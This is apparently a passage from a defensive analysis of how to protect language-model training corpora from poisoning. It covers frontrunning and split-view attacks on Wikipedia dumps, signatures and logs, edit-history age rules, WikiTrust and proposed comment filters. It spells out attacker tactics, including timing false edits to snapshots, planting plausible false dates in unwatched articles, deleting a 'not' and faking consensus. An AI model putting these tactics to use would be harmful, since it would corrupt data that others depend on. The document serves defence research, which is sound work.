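Companies may know the guidance only from their lawyers' summaries, and two of these describe the attacks poorly. Alston & Bird's *NSA, CISA, FBI, and International Partners Issue Joint Guidance* (2025) describes split-view poisoning as manipulating "different subsets of the data" to cause specific failures that testing misses, which is a different attack. A client who relied on this description might audit its stored files without checking whether the pictures it downloaded were the ones the curator had listed. The firm's account of frontrunning leaves out the short time window that makes the attack work.

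Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025) summarises the agencies' ten general practices, such as encryption and access control. It names neither attack and mentions expired domains only in passing. It also omits the advice to shuffle or delay snapshots, which comes later in the guidance.

The agencies do not seem to have revised the guidance in its first months. In December 2025 the Australian copy of the NSA document still gave 23 May 2025 as its last update. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) published separate guidance on AI supply chains in October 2025 and updated it in March 2026 with seven partner agencies, including the NSA. The newer guidance covers data poisoning in general but does not mention frontrunning or split-view poisoning. It does state that hashes and signatures miss any changes made before publication,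 which is their main weakness.

The March update added advice to quarantine outside data and test it before use, according to the Australian Cyber Security Centre's list of the changes, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026). Automated tests would have trouble detecting frontrun text, because a plausible false sentence looks like any other. The Centre also writes that joint reporting has "confirmed" that attackers are already poisoning training data, but it names no case. If this refers to the May 2025 guidance, that document describes no actual attack either.

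### Signatures, logs and edit histories

Both sets of guidance recommend provenance records. A curator signs a file by computing a signature with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A valid signature shows that the holder of the secret key issued this exact file. If Wikimedia signed a dump containing a false sentence, the signature would still be valid.

The NSA and its partners also want whoever revises a dataset to digitally sign the revision. If wiki editors signed their edits this way, the signatures would show which ones were made with the same key, which could help investigators connect a vandal's edits. But a vandal could still sign false statements, and could create a new key for each account so that the signatures wouldn't link them.

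Content credentials are signed labels that record the origin and later edits of a photograph or other file. The agencies quote earlier guidance that such a label does not by itself show whether the content is "true". For instance, a credential could prove that a picture came from a particular news agency's camera, but not that the caption beside it is accurate.

A signature also doesn't show that everyone received the same file, because a dishonest curator could sign two versions. A public append-only log can reveal this. In a simple design, the curator adds the hash of each new dump, hₙ, to the log and publishes

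Lₙ = H(Lₙ₋₁, hₙ)

where H is a hash function and Lₙ₋₁ is the previous published value. Each value depends on all the earlier entries, so nobody can change an old entry without changing every value after it. If two companies compare their latest values and find them equal, they have seen the same list of dumps. They do have to compare, since a dishonest curator could also show them different logs. The agencies recommend something more limited, a signed append-only ledger of changes in a developer's own database. That helps the developer trace later tampering, but doesn't show what other developers received.

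Signatures and logs record what happens to a file after it is created, but frontrunning changes the web page before then. An edit history covers that earlier period. Software can use Wikipedia's full history to work out which account first added each word and how long the word has remained. *TokTrack* (2017) is a dataset of this kind for English Wikipedia. A developer who consulted such a record could see if a sentence was only five minutes old when Wikimedia copied it. The record still wouldn't show whether the sentence was true, and most other websites don't publish an edit history.

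### Accepting only text that has lasted

A developer could use the edit history to keep only text that had been in an article for at least D days at the capture time, t. An edit made at time e then gets into the corpus only if

t − Δ ≤ e ≤ t − D

No time satisfies this condition if the moderation delay, Δ, is shorter than D. Knowing the capture time to the second doesn't help an attacker, because text added just before the copy is always too new.

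A cruder rule, which works without an edit history, keeps only text that appears in two successive snapshots. In an invented example comparing the two rules, Wikimedia copies an article at 14:05 on 1 June and again at 14:05 on 1 July, and the developer is building a corpus from the July dump.

| Passage | When it was in the article | Seven-day rule | Two-snapshot rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| False sentence timed for the July copy | 1 July, 14:00 to 14:10 | Removed | Removed |
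| False sentence timed for both copies | 14:00 to 14:10 on 1 June and on 1 July | Removed | Kept |
| Correct election result | From 28 June | Removed | Removed |
| Correction of a wrong birth date | From 20 June | Kept | Removed |
| Plausible false date | From 20 May | Kept | Kept |

Both rules stop an ordinary frontrun edit, but the two-snapshot rule doesn't check what happened between the snapshots, so an attacker can time one edit for each (second row). If each edit has a 32% chance of lasting an hour, the rate measured in 2021 and 2022, and the two are independent, both succeed about 10% of the time (0.32²). An attack would get past a one-day age rule about as often, since roughly 10% of reverts took more than a day.

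The drawback of the two rules is that they exclude the election result and the corrected birth date. With monthly dumps, the two-snapshot rule delays all new text by a month and leaves out every article created since the previous dump. If the developer replaces a dropped correction with the June text, the dataset will contain the wrong birth date.

A bad edit must last a day to get past either a one-day hold on the dump or a one-day age rule. The main difference is that the age rule also discards good new text, which the hold keeps. However, a developer can apply an age rule to the published history without waiting for Wikimedia to change anything.

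The last row of the table covers the patient attacker, who puts a believable false date into an article that nobody checks and leaves it there. As with a hold, a limit of a week or a month gives little protection against this.

A simple age rule also misses deletions. If someone removes the word "not" from a sentence five minutes before the copy, every remaining word is old enough to pass.

### WikiTrust

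A research system called WikiTrust dealt with several of these problems long before training data became a concern. It scored text by how well the text survived editing and by who had written and reviewed it.

The first part was a reputation score for editors, which Adler and de Alfaro described in *A Content-Driven Reputation System for the Wikipedia* (2007). An editor's score rose when later editors kept the editor's changes and fell when they soon undid them. Adler and de Alfaro tested the score on the complete French and Italian Wikipedias up to 2005 or 2006, nearly 5.6 million revisions. In the French Wikipedia, other editors largely undid 5.7% of non-anonymous edits within the next couple of revisions. For editors with low reputations, the share was 23.9%.

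The score was therefore informative, but a filter based on it alone would discard too much, because about three quarters of the edits by low-reputation authors were not short-lived. Many of these authors were simply new, and the researchers couldn't trust newcomers by default, because known vandals would then have opened new accounts.

*Assigning Trust to Wikipedia Content* (Adler, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2008) describes a system that uses these reputations to give every word a trust score. New text starts with a score proportional to its author's reputation, but never with full trust. When another editor revises the article and leaves a word alone, the system treats this as a mild endorsement and may raise the word's score, though not above that editor's own reputation. Words near the edit gain more, because the editor probably read them. The system also records who recently raised each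 word's score, so one person can't keep raising it with repeated small edits.

The system also gives the words on either side of a deletion the same low score as new text, so removing a "not" would leave a visible trace. In one example, it highlighted an easily overlooked edit that changed the Danish prime minister's surname from Fogh to Fjogh, a pun on the Danish word for a fool.

Adler and colleagues compared their system with simpler scores based on how many revisions a piece of text had survived. The simpler scores were much easier to manipulate and gave worse results. The researchers also considered elapsed time a poor measure because a busy article may get 50 revisions in a week while an obscure one gets none.

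A test of the word scores used 1,000 randomly chosen English articles with at least 200 revisions each. Words with less than half the maximum score made up 3.4% of the text but 66% of what editors deleted in the next version. A low-scoring word had a 33% chance of being deleted by the next version, compared with 1.9% for words in general.

A frontrun edit from a new account would score low, since nobody trustworthy would have had time to review it. A filter that dropped every word scoring below half the maximum would remove little text from articles like these. But the test left out articles with few revisions, where a patient attacker would hide. It also measured whether editors would delete the text, not whether the text was true. The researchers did not test the scores as a filter for training data.

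*Establishing Trust in Crowdsourced Data* (2025) proposes a similar signal for readers, a "Trust-o-meter" beside an article's title that would show, among other things, how stable the text has been.

### Proposals from 2026

Most web pages have no edit history to score, so proposals for crawled text use cruder information about its source. Graf and colleagues suggest three measures in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* but did not test them.

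The first is to treat comments separately from the main text, either by deleting them before extraction or by giving them their own filters for quality and age. This would close the route the researchers studied for getting text into the corpus, provided the software recognised the comments. Deleting all comments would also remove useful discussions, such as corrections below a technical article.

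The second measure is to give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. It requires no judgement about the text, but it penalises an entire article for having an open comment form beneath it. Requiring an account is also only weak evidence that a page is safe, since an attacker can often create one.

The third is to compare copies of the same page from different crawls and flag pages where new comments have appeared. That would catch text planted just before the latest crawl, but it would also flag every legitimate recent comment. It can't work for pages that Common Crawl has never visited, which made up about a third of the August 2026 crawl. And if the developer accepts any comment that appears in two crawls, an attacker can post on a site where nobody deletes comments and wait for the second crawl.

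The agencies' advice to trust what many websites repeat has the opposite weakness. Someone can create the appearance of agreement by posting the same claim under thousands of articles, or by republishing it on a network of sites as the Pravda network does. The advice would exclude a false sentence timed to get into one Wikipedia article, unless other sites copied it, but it would also exclude true information that only one site reports.

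In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Yage Zhang and colleagues propose using public disclosures. Reddit users had mentioned all three endpoints in the paper's main count of captured pages. A curator could collect such addresses and exclude them without having to recognise the text.

They did not build this filter, but their figures give some idea of how it would have performed. A list based only on the Reddit disclosures would have caught 11.5% of the distinct generated documents they found in Common Crawl, because the rest came from the two undisclosed sites run by Iocaine's developer. A curator who also checked the tool developers' own websites would have caught the rest.

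Disclosures can be wrong as well as incomplete. A curator who blocked all eight reported addresses without checking them would have excluded an ordinary blog, and someone could get a rival's website removed from a corpus by falsely reporting it.
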